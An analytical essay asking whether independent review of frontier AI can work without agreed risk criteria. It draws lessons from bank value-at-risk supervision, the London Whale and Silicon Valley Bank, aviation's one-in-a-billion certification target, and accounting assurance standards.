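# Whether independent review works without settled risk criteria: banks, aircraft, audits and frontier AI

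## The argument that independent review needs agreed standards

In an independent review, outsiders examine how an organisation handles risk. Supervisors question a bank's risk models, aviation authorities examine the design of a new airliner before it carries passengers, and outside accountants check a listed company's books every year. Many people now want the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which could help someone mount a cyberattack or behave in ways their developers did not intend. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, lists state laws, federal bills, executive action and calls from industry, all meant to bring in assessors from outside the companies.

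A common objection is that the comparison with older industries fails. The person who reviews a bank or an aircraft has a number to check against, and nobody has agreed on such a number for AI. Written out in full, the objection looks like this:

1. Independent review works in banking, aviation and accounting.
2. It works there because the reviewers apply quantitative standards on which the parties have agreed.
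3. AI safety has no agreed quantitative standards.
4. Reviewers who lack such standards can offer only their own opinion, or cover for the company.
5. So outside reviewers of AI can offer only opinion or cover, however independent they are.

*Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter in a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes how a standard-setting body writes accounting standards and an independent certified professional then evaluates the business against them. NTIA judged this arrangement "relatively effective", while noting that it has critics. The accounting firm PwC had gone further, urging policy makers to treat financial reporting as the gold standard.

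The argument depends mostly on its second premise. An industry can have both numerical criteria and good reviewers without the criteria making the reviewers good. Perhaps review works because the authority can ground the plane, because investors can sue the auditor, or because the reviewer can see the files. The premise also conflates quantitative criteria with agreed ones, though a company can pick a precise limit for itself and everyone can agree to a rule that contains no number.

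A criterion is the benchmark a reviewer judges against, which may be a number, a rule or a described quality. A criterion is settled if the parties accept it, the reviewed party cannot change it alone, and different reviewers would apply it in the same way. Procedural cover is review that gives an activity legitimacy without changing what anyone knows or does about its risk.

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because "only opinion" makes opinion sound worthless. A patient who asks another surgeon for a second opinion often gets a judgement that isn't based on an agreed number, and may be right to act on it. Whether such an opinion is worth having in AI depends on what the reviewer gets to see and what happens after the review.

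### Independence and criteria are different things to lack

A reviewer is independent if the party under review does not control the reviewer's appointment, pay, access, conclusions or publication. A review can be independent without having criteria, and vice versa.

| | With criteria | Without criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | An outside accountant judges a company's accounts by published accounting rules | An outside expert decides, on personal judgement, whether a new AI model is "safe enough" |
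| Not independent | A restaurant owner checks her own fridge against the legal temperature | A developer's staff declare their own model acceptably safe, by a measure they never wrote down |

Much of the public complaint about AI companies concerns independence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against companies "checking their own homework", and the natural remedy is to bring in an outside reviewer. According to the argument above, this would not help, because the reviewer would still have no agreed standards to judge the companies against.

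Loose criteria and a lack of independence can look the same to outsiders. An auditor who approves every client may be using criteria so loose that everybody passes, or may be afraid of losing the fee. Better criteria would fix only the first problem.

### What accountants require before they give a conclusion

Accountants have their own form of the argument, and for them it is a professional rule. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on matters other than historical financial statements, such as a sustainability report or compliance with a law. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.) Assurance means an independent practitioner's conclusion, written for third parties, on whether something meets stated criteria. Before accepting the job, the practitioner must establish that the criteria are "suitable", which for the IAASB means that they have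 five characteristics:

- Relevance: they produce information that helps the intended users make decisions.
- Completeness: they omit no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners who use them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they produce information free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended users can understand what comes out.

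Those users must also have access to the criteria. If the criteria fall short and cannot be fixed, the practitioner must not treat the job as an assurance engagement. The only exception is work required by law or regulation, which matters now that Illinois has a law requiring audits of AI developers. Even then, the practitioner may not claim to have followed the international standard. A practitioner who finds the problem after starting must consider withdrawing. If they continue, they must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or disclaim a conclusion.

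The IAASB argues that without suitable criteria "any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". Its example is customer satisfaction. One evaluator might count the complaints that a firm resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases over the next three months. The same firm may do well on one measure and badly on the other. Offering a lower level of assurance does not solve the problem, because criteria that are unsuitable for a high level of assurance are also unsuitable for a low one.

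But this rule is much looser than the argument about AI. It rules out vague descriptions of expectations but does not require a number, so a reviewer can conclude, for example, that a company's governance structure conformed with a named set of criteria. The criteria can come from a statute, an expert body, a scholarly journal or a commercial product, or the parties can design them for a single engagement, provided the result does not mislead its users. The company under review may even have written them. Criteria can therefore be suitable even if the industry has not agreed on them.

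If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the subject, the practitioner can also report on that aspect alone. An auditor who doesn't know how much catastrophic risk is tolerable might still be able to conclude whether a developer ran the tests that its published policy promised. That conclusion could be sound without showing whether the model is safe, but a careless reader will mistake it for a finding of safety. The IAASB anticipates this and notes that the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject.

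The profession has already applied the rule to AI. Sibayan (2025), in *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap*, describes a joint report by the Canadian and American professional bodies, which hope that accountants will provide assurance over AI systems. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the two bodies named the lack of suitable criteria as one of the more prominent obstacles. Practitioners have no common frame of reference for judging the qualities that trustworthy AI requires, such as fairness and explainability. One workaround in the report is to have the party responsible for the system, or whoever commissions the engagement, select the criteria. That may satisfy the accountants' rule, but it does little for someone who wanted a benchmark beyond the developer's control.

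Practitioners can also report without giving a conclusion. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, whose rules are in IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the practitioner and the client agree on a list of steps. The practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results, and readers draw their own conclusions. The standard's examples include passenger numbers reported to an aviation authority and the destruction of counterfeit goods. An AI equivalent might be to give a model 500 specified requests for help with a cyberattack and report how many it refused. A second practitioner who repeated the procedure should get an equivalent result, which can't be expected of most judgements about AI risk.

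The drawback is that nobody vouches for the choice of procedures. The practitioner must state in the report that they make no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, and that further procedures might have brought other matters to light. The IAASB flags words such as "certify" and "verify" as potentially misleading in this setting. It also notes that the international ethics code for accountants does not require independence for these engagements, although national rules or a contract may. The practitioner must still be objective, and must refuse the engagement if they know that someone chose the procedures to bias readers. Even so, the company can hire a practitioner who is not independent to carry out procedures it helped choose, and the report will look rather like an audit to readers who skip the disclaimers.

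### Audit as ritual, and the case for a standards board

The suspicion that review may be mere cover predates AI. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that political demands for accountability and control had driven the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. Nobody had first shown that the new audits worked. In his account, they often became what the book's subtitle calls "rituals of verification": auditors tended to check an organisation's control systems and paperwork more than the activity itself, organisations learned to produce whatever could be audited, and everyone came away reassured. When an audit failed, people usually demanded more auditing.

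Power's thesis supports the claim that review can provide cover, but it fits poorly with the claim that review needs agreed standards. Many of the audits he had in mind had plenty of criteria, which were part of the trouble because staff steered their work towards what the auditor would measure. If he is right, an agreed metric for AI safety might just give companies better cover. However, Power (2019) argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that accounting and auditing do not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them.

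In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) make the case for putting standards first in AI. They argue that internal auditing easily becomes safety-washing, their term for a show of safety without the substance. External audit is better but "requires credible standards", and an industry that writes its own standards lacks credibility. This is close to the fourth premise, but they do not want the standards to be permanently fixed. Standards written today, they say, are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. In less than a year ChatGPT got a new underlying model and then the ability to handle images. In early 2023 a program called AutoGPT combined several instances of a text-only model to pursue multi-step plans, a use that, by their account, no internal audit had foreseen. A model that poses no bioterrorism risk now may pose one later if separate biological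 design tools improve.

They therefore propose a standing AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising the methods and have auditors examine the development process and the company's safety culture as well as the finished model. An earlier version of the paper, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024), criticized static standards more harshly. It called creating auditing standards "actively harmful" because doing so produces more inconsistent rules that nobody follows.

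They cite nuclear power, aviation, accounting and medicines as evidence, since each has an independent body that maintains public standards. This comparison has the same gap as the second premise. Those industries have both boards and reviewers, so we would have to look at their history to learn whether the reviewers were useful before the boards existed. A board also cannot standardise what nobody yet knows how to measure, so the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's objection to auditing an immature science is relevant here.

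### Review before criteria

The strongest opposing view is that review can start first and help produce the criteria. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditing to begin now. They want auditors to evaluate a company's systems and practices against its own stated policies, applicable regulation and industry best practice, and to verify the company's claims. If a developer says its model would be hard to steal, for example, an auditor with access to its security systems can look for weaknesses. The auditor can do this without any agreement on how much risk is tolerable, because the developer's claim is the benchmark.

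The proposal would also let auditors define metrics and criteria, not merely validate the methods that companies have already chosen. The standards would change as incidents and results accumulate. Audits are graded on four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and at level 4 an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The levels measure how far one can trust the evidence and how little of it depends on the company's word, so an audit could reach level 4 without anyone having decided how much risk is too much.

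The plan has obvious weaknesses. A company can make modest claims that are easy to verify. Auditors who write their own criteria may disagree with one another, which is the unreliability the accountants' rule is meant to prevent, and companies could then shop for the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop such shopping. They also want an "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve, partly to keep audits from becoming a checkbox exercise. This is close to the board that Manheim and colleagues want, and much of the disagreement is about what has to come first.

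### Four tests of scrutiny

Past cases can help show whether independent review needs agreed standards. To use them, we need a way to tell real scrutiny from review that only provides cover, and it must not assume the answer. Judging a review by whether the reviewers had good criteria would assume that such criteria are needed. Judging it by whether disaster followed is not much better, because years without a disaster may be due to luck or to good engineering that the reviewers did not influence. The four tests below therefore concern the review itself.

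1. Does the review find what insiders missed? This includes problems that some insiders knew about and had not passed on to the people in charge. Repeating the company's own analysis in an outsider's voice does not count.
2. Does it change conduct? Someone redesigns a part, delays a launch, corrects the accounts or drops a claim, and would not otherwise have done so.
3. Can it end in an adverse conclusion? The reviewer must be able to say no in practice as well as on paper, and an actual refusal is the best evidence. A report of agreed-upon procedures fails here by design, however bad its findings.
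4. Does it inform outsiders? Investors, regulators or the public learn something that they could not have worked out from the company's own statements.

The argument is stronger if independent reviewers without settled criteria keep failing these tests, especially if reviewers in one industry failed them at first and began to pass once the criteria were settled. It is weaker if independent reviewers passed most of the tests while the criteria were still missing or disputed. It is also weaker if the numbers in the three model industries are less settled than stated in the second premise, or if they came after the reviewers were already doing useful work.

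The argument is that settled criteria are necessary, so a review that had them and still failed would not refute it. If a reviewer lacked both independence and criteria, and failed, we cannot tell which of the two was to blame. The need for criteria may also differ from test to test. Finding a flaw that the engineers overlooked takes access and skill. Refusing to sign off is harder without a limit that both sides recognise, because the company can always reply that the reviewer is just more nervous than it is.

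## Bank risk limits: numbers that the bank's own models produce

Of the three industries, banking seems to fit the argument best. Traders at a large bank work under risk limits in dollars. Regulators convert measured risk into a minimum amount of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders have to, and a statistical test checks whether the measurements were accurate. But the bank calculates the central risk figure itself. Much of what bank supervisors do also involves no numerical test, including the work that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared with AI evaluation.

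### Value-at-risk and the capital rule

Value-at-risk, or VaR, estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a given period at a given level of confidence. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not measure how much more it could lose on those days. Two portfolios can have the same VaR of $10 million even if one would lose $11 million on such days and the other $500 million.

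To calculate the figure, the bank starts with the positions it holds at the end of the day, uses past market data to estimate how prices and interest rates might move, and finds the loss that only 1% of those movements would cause it to exceed. Its staff make many choices in doing this, such as how many years of data to use and how to treat assets that rarely trade.

The capital rule comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors and central banks whose members write its standards into national law. In April 1993 the committee proposed a standard formula for the risk of losses from market movements. The committee later recounted that many banks replied that their own models were far more accurate and that calculating everything twice would be expensive. It studied the banks' models in 1994 and was reassured enough to change its approach. Its 1996 rules let banks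 use their own models if they also met qualitative standards for risk management. The committee described this change as a response to the industry's request. American regulators put the rules into force through a notice in the Federal Register (1996).

Under the 1996 rule, the bank calculates its VaR over ten days at 99% confidence. Its required capital for market risk is then the larger of two amounts:

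- the previous day's VaR
- the average VaR over the last 60 trading days, times a multiplier of at least 3

Suppose a bank's one-day VaR is steady at $10 million. Multiplying by the square root of ten, a common shortcut, gives a ten-day VaR of about $32 million. With a multiplier of 3, the bank must hold about $95 million of capital. The regulators chose the 99% confidence level, the ten-day period and the multiplier, but the $10 million came from the bank's own model. If that model understates the risk by half and no one notices, the bank has to hold only half as much capital.

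### The traffic-light backtest

The committee anticipated this problem. Its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) set out a test that compares each day's trading result with that day's VaR figure. The test uses one-day figures because a portfolio changes too much over ten days for the comparison to be meaningful. A day counts as an exception if the loss is bigger than the VaR figure. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the last twelve months, about 250 trading days.

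A correct model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. The actual count will vary by luck, and if the days are independent of one another it follows a binomial distribution. The chance that a correct model has five or more exceptions is

1 − Σ C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k), summed over k = 0 to 4,

which is 10.8%. The committee sorted the possible counts into three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, and nothing happens. Five to nine is yellow, and the multiplier normally rises by between 0.40 and 0.85, depending on the count. Ten or more is red, and the multiplier goes from 3 to 4, which would take the bank in the example from $95 million of capital to about $126 million. The supervisor can also forbid the use of the model.

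The committee's published probabilities imply the following chances of landing in each zone:

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

So a model that covers only 98% of days, and so should have twice as many exceptions as the rule intends, still gets a green result about 44% of the time. If trading results follow a normal distribution, that one-point difference in coverage makes the 99% risk figure about 14% larger than the 98% one. For a 97% model the gap is nearly 25%. A stricter cut-off would not fix this, because it would also reject more correct models. If a single exception were enough for rejection, supervisors would reject 92% of them.

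The Basel Committee acknowledged these limits and created the yellow zone because of them. A supervisor who sees six exceptions is supposed to ask why. The bank may have misreported an overseas office's positions, or the market may have moved in a way nobody expected. The size of the losses also matters, though the count doesn't reflect it. The committee allowed rare exemptions even in the red zone, for example after a sudden change in how markets behave.

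The test therefore leaves plenty of room for judgement, but the committee still thought a clear framework, "though limited and imperfect", was better than a "purely judgmental standard". Its best reason was that the framework shifts the burden of proof. After five exceptions, the bank has to show that its model is sound or face a higher capital requirement, without the supervisor having to prove that the model is bad.

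### The London Whale

Banks also use VaR to limit the risk their own traders take. In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had such limits for the bank as a whole and for its Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits. The office held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. Its positions grew so large that others in the market nicknamed the London trader behind them the "London Whale".

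According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits in January. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, which cut its measured risk from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach without any reduction in the positions. Over the first quarter the portfolio's net face value roughly tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

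The office had limits or warning levels on five measures, including VaR. It breached them more than 330 times between January and April. The bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

Another of the bank's risk measures had shown a possible loss of $6.3 billion in February, according to *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, a summary of press coverage from the American Bankruptcy Institute. A senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The figure came close to the final loss partly by luck, since the measure estimated an extreme loss over a year and was not a forecast. Still, it was a warning of the right order of magnitude, months before the public knew of the problem.

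JPMorgan's own task force reported in 2013 that a spreadsheet formula in the new model divided by the sum of two numbers, when its designer had meant to divide by their average. This probably halved the measured volatility. The Basel Committee's 1996 paper had listed nearly the same mistake, a computer dividing by the wrong number, among the possible causes of exceptions.

A backtest would probably have exposed an error this large, but not quickly. If a 99% VaR figure is half what it should be and results follow a normal distribution, the figure covers only about 88% of days, so an exception occurs roughly every eight trading days. Five exceptions would take about two months, and reaching the red zone would take about two more. JPMorgan used the new model from the end of January until May.

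The bank-wide limit gave an early warning, and the traders' superiors had to respond because a breach needed approval from the top. But the bank had set the limit, could raise it, and could replace the model that measured risk against it. Because the reviewed party could change the limit alone, it was not a settled criterion as defined in the first section. The case is therefore only weak evidence against the usefulness of settled criteria, though it is good evidence that a precise dollar figure may not be a settled criterion.

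The case also shows that reviewers with extensive access can fail to act on what they see. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, had about 65 examiners working inside JPMorgan. Such examiners spend all year at one bank, receive its internal risk reports and can question its staff. Few outside reviewers in any industry see as much. The bank made the OCC's work harder by leaving out or delaying information about the portfolio, but the reports that reached the OCC recorded the breaches of the limits. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the OCC did not investigate those breaches at the time.

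### One portfolio, many answers

The Basel Committee's later research suggests that the problem extends beyond one badly run office. For its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, published in January 2013, the Committee gave 15 international banks the same hypothetical portfolios and asked each to measure the risk. Because the portfolios were identical, any difference in the results had to come from how the banks and their supervisors measured risk.

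According to *Bank analysts spooked by huge gulfs in Basel RWA review*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, some banks calculated measures that were 3% of the median, while others calculated measures above 2,500% of it. These are extremes for individual measures, not differences in total capital. A ratio to the median can become very large when the median is close to zero, as it may be for a well-hedged position.

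But when the Basel Committee repeated the exercise with more representative and complex positions, its *Second report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets* (2013) again showed significant variation. The variation typically grew with the complexity of the trades. The committee cautioned that hypothetical portfolios show how much results could vary, not how much they do vary across the banks' real holdings.

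Banks can agree on a 99% standard without agreeing on the dollar figure, because they can plausibly claim that many different models meet it. The banks in the study accepted the same general approach, and a backtest could not easily have distinguished most of their models. On complex portfolios, banking's best-known risk measure did not reliably produce the consistent results that the accountants' rule requires.

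### The replacement, thirty years on

International regulators have since agreed to replace VaR in the capital rule with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Of the two portfolios described earlier, the one that loses $500 million on its bad days has a higher expected shortfall than the one that loses $11 million. The new rules also require a bank to use a standardised calculation if its models aren't good enough.

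In the United States the change was still pending in early December 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), issued with two other agencies in March, would replace VaR with a measure based on expected shortfall and make the standardised approach a "credible fallback". The proposal set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On December 1 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

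The European Union wants to permanently change its version of the new market-risk rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the aim is to let European banks compete on equal terms with American ones, which is a reason about competition rather than how to measure risk. Bank capital rules are more settled than anything in AI safety. But thirty years after the first version, regulators are still negotiating the measure, the formula and the start date, and banks have kept operating throughout.

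### Silicon Valley Bank and findings without a number

Most of a bank examiner's work, unlike the backtest, consists of judging whether the directors understand the bank's risks, whether its plans for a cash shortage are realistic, and whether the internal auditors do their job. If examiners find a problem, they issue a supervisory finding, a written demand that the bank fix it. There is no agreed threshold for inadequate board oversight, so examiners rely on guidance, comparison with other banks and experience.

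Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks in *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. In May 2022, for example, examiners had criticised oversight by the bank's board, its risk management programme and its internal audit.

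The Federal Reserve began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a news report on the official reviews. In its own review, published in April 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the problems they found. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency".

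Silicon Valley Bank had internal numerical limits on interest-rate risk, but according to the Federal Reserve review, it had breached them on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank changed its model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. This reduced the measured risk without any change to the bonds the bank held.

The official numbers did not help much either. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital was above the legal minimum, partly because the rules let a bank of its size ignore paper losses on bonds it might sell. The 2026 proposal would end this for banks with roughly $100 billion to $700 billion of assets, with a five-year transition. But most of Silicon Valley Bank's paper losses were on bonds it had said it would hold to maturity, and the proposal would largely exclude those.

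People still disagree about why the examiners were so slow. The news report on the official reviews attributed part of the delay to a change of culture under Randal Quarles, an earlier vice chair for supervision. Barr's review described staff who felt pressure to gather more evidence before they acted. A later review by the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Its main finding was that staff knew or should have known about the key weaknesses, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026).

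The second review has its own problems with independence and evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justifies it by pointing out, fairly, that the Fed's own staff carried out the first review quickly and with a limited scope. But in a June letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), senators objected that the firm the Fed had hired for the second review had a significant conflict of interest. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) explains that the firm has so far mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews.

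Bowman concludes in *Modernizing financial regulation* that "more findings do not equal better supervision". Under principles the Federal Reserve published in October 2025, examiners should concentrate on material financial risks and have banks fix them early. She has a point, since a bank with 31 open findings can easily work on the wrong ones. But the Fed's first review listed bad management first among the causes, and examiners had already identified it in 2022. If examiners set such findings aside because they are not financial enough, they may overlook the ones that mattered.

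### How the examiners did on the four tests

The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank did better than those at JPMorgan at finding what insiders missed. They identified serious weaknesses in management without a numerical standard for good management, although they underestimated the danger. At JPMorgan, the bank's own risk measures showed the problem, but the examiners overlooked it in the reports they received. So the examiners who had more numbers found less. Two cases can't establish a pattern, especially when both are famous because things went wrong. Supervisors may have prevented many other failures without outsiders knowing.

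Neither group changed the bank's conduct enough to matter. JPMorgan's portfolio kept growing and Silicon Valley Bank kept its bonds. The backtest is designed to do better, because too many exceptions cost the bank money every day until its model improves.

The number helps most when a reviewer needs to reach an adverse conclusion. A red result is itself a refusal, and the supervisor hardly has to argue for it. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners also had the power to act, but they had to build a case first and ran out of time. This supports a weaker form of the argument about AI, that reviewers can find problems without a settled criterion but may struggle to force anyone to fix them. But a rule could shift the burden of proof without a numerical measure of risk, for example by requiring a bank to fix any finding within six months or stop growing.

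Such a rule would still depend on supervisors being free to use it. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* describes a letter in which senators asked Bowman about reports that she had pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained to her. If the reports are right, no metric would make up for examiners losing that freedom.

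Outsiders learned very little in either case. Supervisory findings are confidential, so Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did not know about its 31 open findings until after the run. VaR is public, but in April 2012 JPMorgan told investors that the investment office's average VaR for the quarter was $67 million, without mentioning that the figure came from a new model. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

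## Aviation certification: a target that testing cannot verify

Unlike a bank, which can change its own risk limits, an aircraft manufacturer must meet a safety target set by its regulator. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft carries passengers. FAA rules require any failure that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable", which means about one occurrence per billion flight hours. Testing cannot confirm such a low rate, so reviewers have to judge the manufacturer's reasoning instead.

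### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and for the national rules that followed. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance on the requirement, recounts the steps:

1. In the 1960s the regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. They estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the aircraft's systems. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all the systems together.
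3. They assumed that an airliner has at most 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic. Dividing the limit equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever combination of faults produces it. The third step was a shortcut, because the regulators found it onerous to analyse every hazard and add up the results to check that the total stayed below 10⁻⁷. Sassofia (2024), a training firm, calls the figure of 100 arbitrary in its account of the European rules. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions and each just met its limit, the total would be three times what the regulators intended.

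The FAA adopted the numbers in 1982 and still uses them. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply the same one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
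| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

Meeting the numerical limit is "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA can still treat a calculated rate up to three times the catastrophic limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the calculation because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that no one can work out its probability.

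The FAA certified the original Boeing 737 in 1967, fifteen years before it put figures on these terms. Its engineers then relied on specific design rules and on the fail-safe principle, under which designers assume that any single part will fail. Reviewers therefore had agreed criteria before they had an agreed probability of disaster.

### The rule of three

If a system has a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which drops below 5% once λT is greater than about 3. So after T hours without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/T. This is known as the rule of three.

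Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ requires a T of 3 billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years, and certification happens before the fleet exists. A single failure during the testing would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

### What certifiers check instead

Engineers get around the problem by splitting it into parts they can measure. In a fault tree, they start with a catastrophic outcome and work down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, can fly safely on one, and each pump fails about once per 100,000 hours. A manufacturer can confirm that rate with only 300,000 failure-free hours spread over many pumps. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight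 is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, well below the limit.

The calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. If 1% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire between them, the chance of losing both is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to search for shared causes, including burst tyres, leaking fluids, equipment crowded into one part of the aircraft, and mistakes in manufacturing or maintenance, but no formula guarantees that they have found every cause.

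Software makes this harder. Two computers running the same program will fail in the same way at the same moment, so a second computer gives no protection against a design error. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered having separate teams write different versions of the program and letting the versions vote. They concluded that neither this nor either of two other approaches could establish the failure rates that regulators want.

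They first calculated how long it would take to test a system against a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Next they considered extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on under 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take hundreds of thousands of years.

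The calculated benefit of voting among versions of a program depends on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independence implies that two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Better programs might share fewer mistakes, but Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody could confirm this for programs reliable enough for aircraft. Even if testers ran two such versions for a century without seeing a shared failure, their estimate of the risk could still be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

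The industry's main software standard, DO-178, therefore doesn't set a failure rate. It grades software from level A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to level E, where an error would not affect safety. At the higher levels, developers have to trace the code back to written requirements and have someone other than the author check much of the work. At level A, they must also test that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. A reviewer can establish whether the developers did these things, but can only assume that the resulting software will fail less than once in a billion hours.

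Certifiers also rely on experience, since a manufacturer can often support its case by showing that a new system closely resembles one that has flown safely for years. In *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer argues that this reliance on proven designs is the main reason airliners are so safe. He contends that tests and calculations could not have established their reliability in advance, and that the appearance of strict measurement hides how much regulators depend on judgement. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, accumulate enormous numbers of flight hours on them, and investigate what goes wrong. If Downer is right, adopting aviation's numerical target will not make a new kind of machine as reliable as an airliner.

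### Is an unverifiable target any use?

Ladkin (2005) recommended that engineers give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), who worked at a British defence laboratory, partly answered this in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He accepted that measuring software reliability would not be practical in every case, so standards were unlikely to require it. But he argued that it was possible in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who only followed a standard might miss chances to reduce risk.

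A broader defence of the target is that it forces designers to add backups and keep them separate, because hardly any single component can achieve 10⁻⁹. Reviewers can also use the number to reject a design without waiting for an accident. If a manufacturer's own fault tree gives a rate of 10⁻⁶ for losing the aircraft, the design fails. Evidence can refute a claimed rate far more quickly than it can confirm one.

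This is a good reason to keep the target, but reviewers can't measure an aircraft against it. They check a calculation whose inputs and assumptions come largely from the manufacturer, much as bank supervisors rely on the bank's own model. Although the one-in-a-billion limit itself is settled, two careful reviewers could still disagree about whether an aircraft meets it.

### Writing criteria for a new technology

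If a new aircraft has a "novel or unusual" feature for which the existing regulations are inadequate, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that aircraft. They are meant to provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. The manufacturer helps develop them, the FAA invites public comments, and the final version is binding.

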